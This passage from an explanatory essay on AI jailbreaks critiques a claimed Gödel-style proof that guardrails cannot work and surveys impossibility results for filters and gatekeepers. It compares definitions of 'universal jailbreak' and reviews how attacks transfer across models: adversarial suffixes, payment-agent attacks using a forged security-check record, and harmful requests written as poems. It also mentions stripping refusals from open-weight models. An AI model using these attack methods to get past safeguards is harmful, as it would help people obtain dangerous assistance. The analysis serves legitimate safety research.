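For the first part, there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most *n* bits, and each outputs at most one string, so together they can output only finitely many prompts. But the set of prompts that the policy blocks, which Vassilev writes as Γ, is infinite. Vassilev argues that if it were finite, putting a harmless sentence in front of its longest prompt would give a longer prompt that also belongs to it. So infinitely many blocked prompts have no program of at most *n* bits that outputs them, and T is true of each.

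The second part uses a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, from short to long. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some blocked prompt *x* needs a program of more than *n* bits, and then it outputs *x*. Writing *n* into this program takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest has a fixed length. If the fixed part takes a million bits and *n* is two million, then *n* takes 21 bits and the whole program is about 1,000,021 bits long. If the search succeeded, this program would output a prompt that no program of two million bits or fewer can output. The program is too short to do that, so the search never succeeds. The checker therefore accepts no proof of T for any blocked prompt, even though T is true of infinitely many of them.

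The mathematics is sound as long as the checker never accepts a proof of something false and a program can list the blocked prompts. The abstract of Vassilev's journal version leaves out Gödel and mentions only "information-theoretic limitations", which fairly describes a result about program lengths.

### From "the checker cannot prove this" to "the prompt gets through"

The prompt *x* in the proof comes from Γ, which Vassilev defines as the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable *and blocks*. The checker can't verify that *x* has no short program, but this doesn't imply that *x* gets through, and by definition it doesn't. A filter that blocks every prompt containing a certain word will block *x* if *x* contains that word, regardless of which programs could output *x*.

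The argument does not depend on harm either. The proof works just as well if Γ is the set of all prompts about gardening, but nobody would conclude that some gardening prompts evade every attempt to recognise them. Vassilev's own Theorem 4 extends the result from prompts that a policy blocks to truths in general. He proves it by applying the same argument to all prompts, which shows how little the policy matters.

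The intended argument was probably different. Before the theorem, Vassilev gives "*x* is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable" as an example of a statement that a checker might have to verify. If there were a harmful prompt for which the checker could never verify that statement, and if the system blocked only what the checker had verified, the prompt would get through. But the proof uses the statement about program length instead, and the earlier statement can't simply be substituted for it. The search program has to go through the members of Γ, so some procedure must be able to list them. If Γ were the set of all harmful prompts, this procedure would eventually confirm every one of them as harmful, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

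Suppose a filter refuses everything. Its policy blocks all prompts, so Γ is infinite and Theorem 2 applies. The checker still can't prove that certain prompts have no short program, but no prompt gets past the filter. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that some prompt evades a filter's policy.

Vassilev surely had useful systems in mind, but his proof never assumes that a system is useful, so it doesn't exclude such a filter, even if nobody would deploy one. He presents his result as stronger and more general than earlier ones because it assumes only that AI systems compute, but a result that general also covers systems that can't be jailbroken.

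Some earlier work did have the right kind of premise, that the model has some probability, however small, of showing the behaviour. From this and further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that for each such behaviour some prompt makes the model likely to show it, and that longer prompts can make it likelier still. Vassilev reasonably objects that the further assumptions, which include being able to split the model into distinguishable components, may not hold in practice. But the theorem, unlike his conclusion, correctly excludes a system that always refuses, because such a system has no probability of giving harmful help.

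A system that refuses everything is safe, but a safe system can also be useful. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes a filter that replaces any output a judge program finds unsafe with a fixed reply that the judge is known to accept. Every output is then safe by the judge's standard, whatever the prompt. If the judge also accepts all the harmless outputs that users need, the filter leaves them unchanged. The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, and for real language models judging is the hard part. Still, a theorem about program lengths can't show whether a particular judge makes mistakes about harmful outputs.

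Whether incompleteness leads to a breach or an unnecessary refusal also depends on what the system does when it can't decide. A system that allows any prompt it can't prove harmful may let a harmful one through because of a gap in what it can prove. If it instead blocks any prompt it can't prove harmless, the same kind of gap leads it to refuse a harmless request.

The newsletter writer disesdi skips over this, calling it a "pure, logical, mathematical fact" that "AI is unsecurable through guardrails", and then recommends their own continuous monitoring architecture as the only viable defence. Vassilev counts monitoring as a guardrail, so if his theorem did show that guardrails can't secure an AI system, it would apply to any fixed monitoring system too.

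Nobody appears to have published a detailed criticism of the proof, so there is no reply from Vassilev to weigh against these objections. Most of his practical advice holds up despite them. In the NIST announcement he recommends constant red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), continuous updates, and plans for limiting damage and recovering quickly. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. The case for this advice rests on testers' repeated success at breaking real systems and doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

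### Prompts that fit in a context window

Real systems accept prompts only up to a maximum length, the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. The argument that infinitely many of them lack short programs therefore no longer works. Vassilev addresses this in Theorem 3, which has the same form as Theorem 2 but covers only prompts that fit in the window.

The proof has two cases. In the first, at least one blocked prompt has no program of *n* bits or fewer that outputs it, and the earlier argument works. In the second, every blocked prompt has a program that short, so T is false of all of them. Vassilev writes that the checker then accepts no proof of T "and the theorem is satisfied". But the theorem is that there is a *truth* the checker can't verify. A checker that accepts no proof of a falsehood is working correctly, so this case gives no example of such a truth.

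This case is not rare. A window of a million tokens, at Vassilev's average of four characters per token and eight bits per character, holds about 32 million bits. A program that contains a prompt and prints it is only slightly longer than the prompt, so T is false of every prompt in the window once *n* is a little over 32 million. The first case also requires *n* to exceed the length of the search program, which contains the checker. If the checker includes a neural classifier with a billion parameters at eight bits each, the search program is at least eight billion bits long as written. With *n* that large, only the second case can arise. A checker made of a small set of written rules could allow the first case, but even then the unverifiable truth would be about program length.

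For a finite set of prompts, a perfect filter exists in principle as a table that marks each possible prompt "block" or "allow". Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, make a similar point about finite sets of inputs to AI agents, and add that the existence of such a table doesn't mean anyone can produce it. Vassilev is right that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every string that fits in a modern context window, but a system may be secure even if nobody can try every prompt on it. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), the claim that a program has no exploit covers every input, so a single exploit refutes it, while only a proof can establish it. Such proofs exist for some limited claims, as with the erase-and-check method of Kumar and colleagues.

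### Later impossibility results

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses much the same mathematics as Vassilev but draws a narrower conclusion. For any fixed formal verifier, there are cases in which an AI system complies with its policy but the verifier can't certify that it does. This is the weaker quantifier order, because the cases can differ from one verifier to another. The verifier also fails only by not certifying a compliant system, which isn't a breach of the policy.

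Two papers from November 2026 go further. Both concern AI agents that write programs and a gatekeeper that decides which programs may run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is about a gatekeeper that uses a rulebook to certify programs. The rulebook is *sound* if it never certifies a program that performs a forbidden action. The paper proves that every sound rulebook fails to certify some safe program, and shows how to write that program: "if this rulebook certifies me, perform the forbidden action; otherwise do nothing." If the rulebook certified this program, the program would perform the forbidden action, so a sound rulebook can't certify it. The program therefore does nothing, which makes it safe.

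The program depends on the rulebook, and the order of the quantifiers can't be reversed. Once somebody has established that a program is safe, another rulebook can approve it by name and still be sound. So although every sound rulebook misses some safe program, each safe program is approved by some sound rulebook. The construction is a Skolem function of the kind described in the previous section, and it can be computed mechanically. For each rulebook, it finds a harmless program that the rulebook fails to approve.

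One of Pérez-Acle's simulations shows that a gatekeeper's error rate can be a poor measure of danger. He gave each program a time limit and tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program written to get that gatekeeper's verdict and then do the opposite. The gatekeeper that always permits and the one that always forbids were both wrong at all eight time limits. But the one that always permits let the forbidden action happen every time, while the other's only errors were refusing programs that would have done nothing.

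His theory represents usefulness as a list of programs that the gatekeeper must admit. If the list is empty, the gatekeeper can satisfy every safety rule by refusing everything. If the list contains only a simple, recognisable kind of program, such as those that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can admit them all and still admit nothing forbidden. The task becomes impossible if the list contains every safe program. eBPF, a system already in use for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, takes the middle course by admitting only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

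Franco and Gershenson call a guardrail *sound* for a set of dangerous programs if it blocks all of them, and *complete* if it blocks nothing else. They prove that no algorithm is both sound and complete for the set of all programs that behave like a given dangerous one. A guardrail that blocks everything is sound, though not useful, so the theorem doesn't imply that every guardrail lets some dangerous programs through. Their result about blacklists does imply this for any finite blacklist, because a dangerous program has infinitely many rewritten versions that do the same thing, for example with added parts that never run. But different blacklists may miss different versions, and a defender can add any particular version to the list.

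| Result | For every | There is | What happens if the guardrail refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev, Theorem 2 | checker | a truth that it can't verify | nothing gets through, though the theorem still holds |
| Pérez-Acle | sound rulebook | a safe program that it doesn't approve | it approves no safe program |
| Franco and Gershenson, guardrails | algorithmic guardrail | a dangerous program that it allows or another program that it blocks | it blocks harmless programs |
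| Franco and Gershenson, blacklists | finite blacklist | a dangerous program that it allows | a finite list can't do this |

Both November papers treat finite systems differently from Vassilev. Franco and Gershenson find that when context, stored values and running time are limited, a procedure can decide whether an agent is safe, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time. Pérez-Acle likewise finds that a checker can always be right about programs with a time limit, but sometimes needs about as long as it would take to run the program to that limit. Neither result shows that hard cases are common. When Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe program among those whose status he could determine.

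*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) is the one result here that yields a single prompt for every defence it covers. It concerns defences that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. Let f(x) score how harmful the model's response to prompt *x* is, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The theorem covers defences that are continuous, so that very similar prompts stay similar after rewriting, and that preserve usefulness by leaving every safe prompt unchanged. There is a prompt *z* with f(z) = τ that every such defence must also leave unchanged.

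The theorem as stated allows *z* to depend on the defence, but the same *z* works for every defence in the class. If the space of prompts is connected (not split into separate pieces) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, then some prompt *z* lies exactly at the threshold, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. A continuous defence that leaves all those safe prompts unchanged must also leave *z* unchanged. The choice of *z* depends on the model's scores and the threshold, not on the defence. So for a given model we get ∃z ∀D D(z) = z, which has the quantifier order of the stronger claim. This order relies on an extra premise about a shared weakness, which is that every defence in the class has to leave the same safe prompts unchanged.

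This falls well short of a prompt that defeats all guardrails. The response to *z* only just reaches the threshold, and the paper needs further assumptions to show that clearly unsafe prompts also survive. An ordinary filter isn't continuous, because it can pass one prompt and replace a nearly identical one with a refusal. For finite sets of prompts, *The Defense Trilemma* shows instead that a defence that makes every prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same one and so lose information. This loss hardly matters for a filter that gives the same refusal to every harmful request.

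## What do testers mean by a universal jailbreak?

Testers usually mean one technique that gets a particular system to help with a wide range of harmful requests. "Universal" refers to the requests, so the technique need not work on any other system. PointGuard AI's glossary is unusual in also requiring that it work across several families of models. Testers differ much more on how many requests must succeed and how good the answers must be.

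### Where the word comes from

The word "universal" comes from research on image classifiers. An ordinary adversarial example uses an alteration computed for one image, which may not work on others. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single small alterations that made a given classifier mislabel most of the photographs they were added to. They called these alterations universal perturbations because the same one worked across different images. The classifier stayed fixed, and whether the alteration also fooled other classifiers was a separate question.

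By 2023, researchers were also applying the word "universal" to jailbreaks, as in Zou and colleagues' paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. An attacker can add the same suffix to many harmful requests. The request takes the place of the photograph, and the suffix takes the place of the alteration. In the title, "universal" means that the attack works across many requests, and "transferable" means that it also works on other models.

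Testers of jailbreaks have to decide what an answer must contain before they count it as a success, whereas any wrong label can count as a success against an image classifier.

### The definitions in use

The AI Security Institute (AISI), where Davies works, applies the term to attacks that work "across a range of malicious requests for a given model". This wording, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, refers to a single model but doesn't specify a number of requests. AISI adds that the universal jailbreaks it has found reliably extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Its best-known comparison of two systems, however, measured how long an expert took to reach a high rate of compliance. AISI warns that compliance alone doesn't show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

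That comparison used only requests that the developers had trained their systems to refuse. This restriction is sensible because AISI has also found systems that answer some malicious requests without any jailbreak, and an answer to one of those requests doesn't show that an attack worked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested that family of models, uses "universal jailbreak" to mean one that can succeed on many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. OpenAI set a low initial threshold for the private firms that tested its safeguards. An attack had to produce prohibited output on "multiple examples", which could mean as few as two. OpenAI then tried the attacks on longer tasks, including those in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

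*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak that works only for explosives can therefore count as universal.

Anthropic treats universality as a matter of degree. In its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, "breadth" depends on how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Usefulness to experts has a separate score, so a jailbreak can rate high on breadth and low on usefulness, or the reverse.

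Breadth matters because serious misuse usually takes many steps. OpenAI argues that cyberattacks require dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that needing a new jailbreak for each one would make the work worse and far more expensive. Even a universal jailbreak has to be very reliable to get through a task this long. If a single block ends a 200-step task, a jailbreak that has an independent 99% chance of getting past the safeguards at each step completes the task only 13% of the time. At 75% per step, it would almost never finish. An attacker who can retry blocked steps will do better.

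This makes the percentages hard to compare. For example, OpenAI calls a jailbreak universal although its success rate was at best 10%, far below the 75% that Timm and colleagues require. It was the best jailbreak from automated searches that took over 700,000 GPU-hours. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly impaired the model. With the safeguards active, the model solved 10.0% of tasks using the jailbreak, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. But these figures refer to whole tasks with hundreds of interactions, so the 10% result is compatible with the jailbreak having got past the original safeguards in most steps.

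OpenAI also asks whether a jailbreak "transfers" to various cybersecurity tasks. This tests breadth over requests, since the model stays the same.

### How the verdict depends on the definition

Suppose a tester tries two templates on the same system, using ten biology requests and ten cyber requests that the system refuses when asked directly. Without its safeguards, the same model answers 16 of the 20 accurately.

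| | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology requests answered | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Cyber requests answered | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Accurate answers | 2 | 14 |
| **Is it universal if it must…** | | |
| get answers to multiple requests? | yes | yes |
| get answers to over 75% of requests in at least one domain? | yes | no |
| get nearly as many accurate answers as the model gives without safeguards? | no | yes |

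The first criterion is close to OpenAI's initial check, and the second matches Timm and colleagues' threshold if any answer counts as a success. The third is one way to make AISI's remark about accuracy precise. Template 2 produces seven times as many accurate answers as Template 1, but only Template 1 meets the 75% threshold. If a tester reported only that one of the two templates was universal, readers could not tell which template was meant.

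How universal a jailbreak appears also depends on which requests are tested. Template 1 gets answers to 80% of the biology requests but only 45% of the whole set, so a tester could make it look much more or less universal by changing the mix of requests.

### What AISI found

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, so the time each jailbreak took is more informative than whether one was found. The ten-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks described earlier were both universal and concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI doesn't name the two systems, but says the later one required a new universal jailbreak. It estimates that the seven-hour jailbreak took about 40 times as much effort as the other, and expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop something similar.

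Davies calls time a rough metric, and the 40-fold figure may overstate or understate how much the safeguards improved. The seven hours include developing a new attack, while the ten minutes leave out the work of devising the public attack, which exaggerates the difference. But Davies also reports that his team's attacks become more sophisticated whenever defenders make progress. If the testers improved in the six months between the two systems, then with their earlier skills they would have needed even longer for the second.

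Two systems do not establish an industry-wide trend. Davies also compared recent models from different companies and found that some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. According to AISI, basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems.

A more recent case is GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model when it launched in July 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got this model to help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI gives the details of AISI's tests. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI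 had worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This account comes from OpenAI, as AISI's blog had listed no post about Sol's safeguards as of 26 October 2026.

Comparing "within hours" with the earlier seven hours doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving. The later requests concerned cyberattacks instead of biology, and OpenAI gave AISI's testers information that ordinary attackers don't have. The testers knew the exact wording of the policy, could read the safety monitor's reasoning, and saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

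Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in the same model in the week of 13 July. Their result is compatible with AISI's. They tested fixed combinations of mostly public techniques and deliberately left out procedures that adapt to the target's responses. They also tested after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported. None of the attacks they tried met their threshold, but they say this doesn't guarantee security.

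### The finding in symbols

As before, B(a,s,r) means that attack *a* gets system *s* to help with request *r*. AISI's finding is then roughly

∀s ∃a (for most r) B(a,s,r),

where *s* ranges over the systems AISI tested and *r* over the requests in the test. "Most" stands in for AISI's "range of malicious requests", which has no exact threshold.

This is stronger than the claim that every system has some attack that works on at least one request, ∀s ∃a ∃r B(a,s,r). An attack that works on most requests also meets that lower bar, but one that works on a single request may fail on all the others.

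A claim of intermediate strength, ∀s (for most r) ∃a B(a,s,r), allows a different attack for each request. Suppose ten people each post a screenshot of the same chatbot answering a different forbidden question. They have shown that each of those ten requests can succeed, but each may have needed a different attack. Concluding that the chatbot has a universal jailbreak would be a quantifier shift within a single system, across requests instead of safeguards. To avoid it, a tester has to try the same attack on the whole set of requests.

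AISI's finding still doesn't imply the stronger claim, ∃a ∀s (for most r) B(a,s,r), because the attack may differ from one system to the next. AISI's timings for two systems don't show whether one attack would have been enough for both. The public attack presumably failed on the later system, but the new attack might have worked on the earlier one too.

Search procedures make the finding easier to misread. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it describes as an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The claim that one technique breaks several of the strongest defences could be true even if each jailbreak the technique generated worked on only one of them, because "technique" would then refer to the search procedure.

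The domain can also vary from one system to the next. Written out more fully, the finding is

∀s ∃d ∃a (for most r in d) B(a,s,r),

where *d* is a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. The two jailbreaks that AISI timed were for biology, while those that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 Sol were for cyberattacks. "Every system has a universal jailbreak" therefore doesn't imply that every system has one for biological weapons. This gap is important in practice, because AISI has often found it much easier to jailbreak a model for requests outside biology.

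### What "every system tested" leaves out

AISI concentrates on leading models, and its December 2025 findings cover systems released up to October 2025. It had studied more than 30 systems by then, though it may not have studied the safeguards of each. The sample includes some of the best-defended systems available, so even though it is not random, it would be surprising if ordinary commercial systems with weaker safeguards did better. The findings are weaker evidence about future systems with different kinds of safeguards.

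A tested system is also a particular version of a product. OpenAI could change GPT-5.6 Sol after each of AISI's reports, so a jailbreak from one round might not have worked in the next. A developer can't update a model in this way once anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). People with the weights can cheaply remove the model's trained tendency to refuse and switch off any separate monitoring. This gets past the safeguards for a very wide range of requests at once, but doing it to a closed model would require access to its weights.

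The finding is about what expert testers can do, often with the developer's cooperation. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly ask for harmful help, so an ordinary attacker might lose access before finding a jailbreak that took AISI's experts several hours. This protection is weaker once somebody publishes the jailbreak, because later users don't have to find it themselves.

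## Does one attack work against every model?

Probably no single attack works against every model, judging by the studies that ran the same attacks on several models. Some attacks worked on most of the models in a study, while others worked on only one or two. Three recent comparisons covered between 4 and 25 models each. Each included at least one model that resisted every attack tried, so no attack worked on all the models in any of the three.

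To test the stronger claim, researchers have to run the same attacks on every model, as in the three-by-three table. If they develop a new attack for each model, they fill in only one entry per column, so they can't tell whether any single attack works on all the models.

### The suffixes of 2023

The best-known claim that attacks carry over between models comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used the Greedy Coordinate Gradient search described earlier to look for suffixes, usually meaningless to humans, that make a model more likely to begin by agreeing to a harmful request. They ran the search on many requests and several small open models at once, so a suffix scored well only if it worked across them. They then tested the suffixes on commercial chatbots whose internals they couldn't see. Success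 rates reached 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

One caption in the paper describes a single prompt that "consistently circumvents the alignment" of ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. That is the stronger claim for those four systems, and whether it is true depends on how often an attack has to work. The suffixes did break Claude if one harmful answer is enough, but not if an attack has to work for most requests. According to Zou and colleagues, Claude never gave such answers otherwise. The 84% is also a maximum, and the best results on different models may come from different suffixes.

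Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffixes from the same kind of search on 13 open models. They ran the search three times on each of three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered. The suffixes worked on some models, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

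The developers of those three models trained them for safety on comparisons between better and worse answers, while the developers of most of the vulnerable models had trained them only to imitate good answers. Running the search directly on the more resistant models didn't help much. Suffixes found on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa, although the two are different sizes of the same model. When Meade and colleagues ran the search on both at once, two of the three resulting suffixes got no harmful answers from either. Some suffixes therefore fail to transfer because the search didn't find a working attack.

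The two papers' titles seem to contradict each other because they use "universal" differently. Zou and colleagues call a suffix universal if it works across requests, and Meade and colleagues found many that do. Most suffixes that worked on the vulnerable models also worked on new requests from five other collections. However, Meade and colleagues deny that suffixes reliably work across models. They reproduced Zou and colleagues' success on GPT-3.5 but saw little effect on GPT-4.

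They also explicitly leave open whether some suffix transfers to the resistant models. Their evidence couldn't rule this out, since they tried only a few dozen of an astronomical number of possible suffixes. It does support the claim that their search procedure usually fails to find a suffix that works on most other models.

Even a small change to a model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) reports suffixes that worked well on three base models but never worked on versions of the same models adapted with LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining that adds a small number of new weights.

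### Attacks on payment agents

A more recent test uses attacks that people wrote by hand and models that were current in September 2026. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public competition that offered $6,500 in prizes. Participants tried to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into making payments that its rules didn't allow. Uchibeke then replayed the 4,371 attacks on 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

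The competition had five levels with different payment rules. At Levels 2 to 4, the agent was allowed to pay only recipients on an approved list, and an attack succeeded if money went to anyone else. Uchibeke counted successes from the record of payments, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the model wrote. Each of the 2,809 attacks at these levels ran in two forms, one with only the attacker's last message and one with all the attacker's messages in order.

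| Models beaten | Attacks, last message only | Attacks, all messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,799 | 2,736 |
| 1 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 0 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

The most successful attack beat 5 of the 14 models, and most of the other successful attacks beat one or two. Five models never paid an unapproved recipient at these levels, so the weaker claim, that every model is beaten by at least one attack, is also false for this list of attacks.

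These figures probably understate how many models the attacks could beat. Uchibeke ran each attack only once per model in each form, although a model's responses vary from run to run. An attack with a 30% chance of working on each of the 14 models would beat about four of them in a single run, and would look as if it worked only on those four. The participants also wrote their messages for one live agent and had no reason to make them work on others. A replay sends the same messages whatever the new model replies, whereas a human attacker could have adjusted them.

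The successes also came from few people. All 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 sessions, and 67 of them came from a single participant's session. In the full-conversation replays, 111 of the 113 forbidden payments at Level 2 came from one technique, a forged record of a security check. The technique worked at least once on seven of the models, but no single attack text that used it worked on more than five.

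The answer also depends on what counts as a success. At Level 4, 809 prompts led all 14 models to request a payment, and every payment went through. But all the money went to the approved recipient, and the agent had instructions to make such payments when they came with the right documents. Counting requests as successes would turn these prompts into 809 attacks that beat every model.

Transfer was much more common at Level 5, where 386 of the 853 attacks, replayed in full, succeeded against at least one model, and 13 succeeded against thirteen models. The agent had no permission to pay anyone at this level, but its instructions said to use the payment tool anyway and that a guard would intercept the payment. When Uchibeke removed the guard, the payments went through, and more than two thirds of them went to the bank's own mailboxes, not to an attacker. The tester had instructed every model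 to attempt a forbidden payment, so an attack needed to add little. That instruction created a shared weakness that one attack could exploit in almost every model.

The guard is a program that checks each payment against the rules before it goes through. At Levels 2 to 4 it stopped every forbidden payment and allowed more than 25,000 permitted ones. Most of the data are public, but an independent replication would be useful because Uchibeke founded the company that develops the guard. Putting the same guard in front of 14 models also means that a way past it would remove that protection from all 14.

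### Hundreds of jailbreaks on two models and none on two others

Most jailbreak research is about harmful requests, which have little to do with the payment rules in that competition. Timm and colleagues tested harmful requests for FAR.AI's leaderboard. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which an attacker could combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 put together by an experienced tester, on the leading models of four companies.

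Their test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Testing every combination on all of them would have cost too much, so they started with 8 requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half of those moved on to 24 per domain, and those that passed again moved on to all 72, where the threshold for a universal jailbreak was 75%.

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert combinations (of 500) | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
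|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |

The costs are for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

No combination was a universal jailbreak for all four models, but at least 116 of the expert's 500 combinations were universal on both Grok and Gemini, though perhaps for different domains. The overlap must be at least that large because 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, which adds up to 616. Attacks can carry over between models from different companies when neither is well defended.

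Timm and colleagues also compared the techniques one by one. Some raised the success rate on both models in every domain, while others raised it in some domains and lowered it in others. They had rewritten the published techniques before testing them because companies often block the exact texts that circulate online. In their view, the underlying mechanism is what transfers. This fits the payment attacks, where one technique worked on more models than any single message did.

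The two zeros in the table don't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have no universal jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute had already found some for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the tests could have missed many even among the leaderboard's own combinations. Suppose one combination in a thousand is a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. There would be more than 100,000 of them, yet 1,000 random draws would miss every one 37% of the time. The expert's 500 combinations make the zeros more impressive but are still a tiny part of the total.

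The scoring may also have hidden some jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used automated judges, which missed 23.6% of the successes that human labellers recognised. If the judges missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The judges rarely counted a failure as a success, so the hundreds of jailbreaks on the other two models are more certain than the zeros.

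An attacker may not need either the weaker or the stronger claim to be true. Someone who wants harmful help from any capable model needs only one model and one attack that breaks it, ∃s ∃a B(a,s). Timm and colleagues warn that people can "shop around" for another model if one refuses them. Even if the two best-defended models resist attack, that does little to stop such a person unless those models can give help that the others can't.

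### The poems

The most widely reported claim that one jailbreak works on nearly every model came from a study of jailbreaks written as poems. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 models from nine companies. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems.

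Results varied widely around the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to two each, GPT-5 mini to one, and GPT-5 nano to none. The two most successful poems each worked on 21 of the 25 models, and the least successful worked on 6, so no poem worked on every model. The weaker claim, that every model is vulnerable to at least one of the poems, is also false, because none of them worked on GPT-5 nano.

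The paper's text overstates the results in its tables. It states that poetry "systematically bypasses safety mechanisms across all evaluated models", but the result for GPT-5 nano contradicts this. It also puts the success rate on Anthropic's models at 45–55%, but the table gives 10%, 35% and 45%.

A fairer reading is that "universal" describes the technique of rewriting a request as verse, not any particular poem. Each of the 20 poems contains its own request, so the poems alone can't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the request. To separate them, Bisconti and colleagues had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 43% overall, which is good evidence that the style matters. Verse worked well against many models, but it didn't help at all against at least one. The share rose from 9% to 77% on one DeepSeek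 model and only from 0.8% to 1.5% on GPT-5 nano, and it fell from 2.3% to 0.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some of that resistance may have little to do with safeguards. Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand the request in a metaphorical poem. If so, a more capable model with the same safety training could be easier to jailbreak this way.

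*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) notes that *Futurism* reported the study under a headline about a "universal" jailbreak for nearly every AI. The headline is accurate if it means that nearly every model could be jailbroken by some poem, since 24 of the 25 were. Many readers probably took it to mean that a single poem works on nearly every model. The New York Times article that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reported that the researchers had tricked 31 AI systems, but the November 2025 paper lists only 25.

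The three comparisons have the same overall pattern, although each uses its own standard of success:

| Comparison | Attacks | Models | Most models beaten by one attack | Models that no attack beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisconti and colleagues, poems | 20 | 25 | 21 | 1 |
| Uchibeke, Levels 2 to 4 | 2,809 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Timm and colleagues | 1,500 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The last column may look surprising, because the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025. But the institute's experts can keep adjusting their attack to the system they are testing. In the three comparisons, the researchers fixed their attacks before running them, so a model had to resist only those attacks.

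### Why some attacks transfer

One poem worked on 21 of 25 models, which would be unlikely if attacks were specific to one model. One explanation is that the models learned from similar data. Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked best on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models used in the search, had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers more direct evidence. Training one model on another's answers to harmless requests made jailbreaks transfer better between them.

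The same paper finds that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer when it is stronger and when the two models' *representations* are more alike. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes internally from an input. According to the paper, lenient judges also make transfer look more common than it is. If a judge counts any cooperative-sounding reply as a success, an attack can seem to work even when the reply contains nothing useful.

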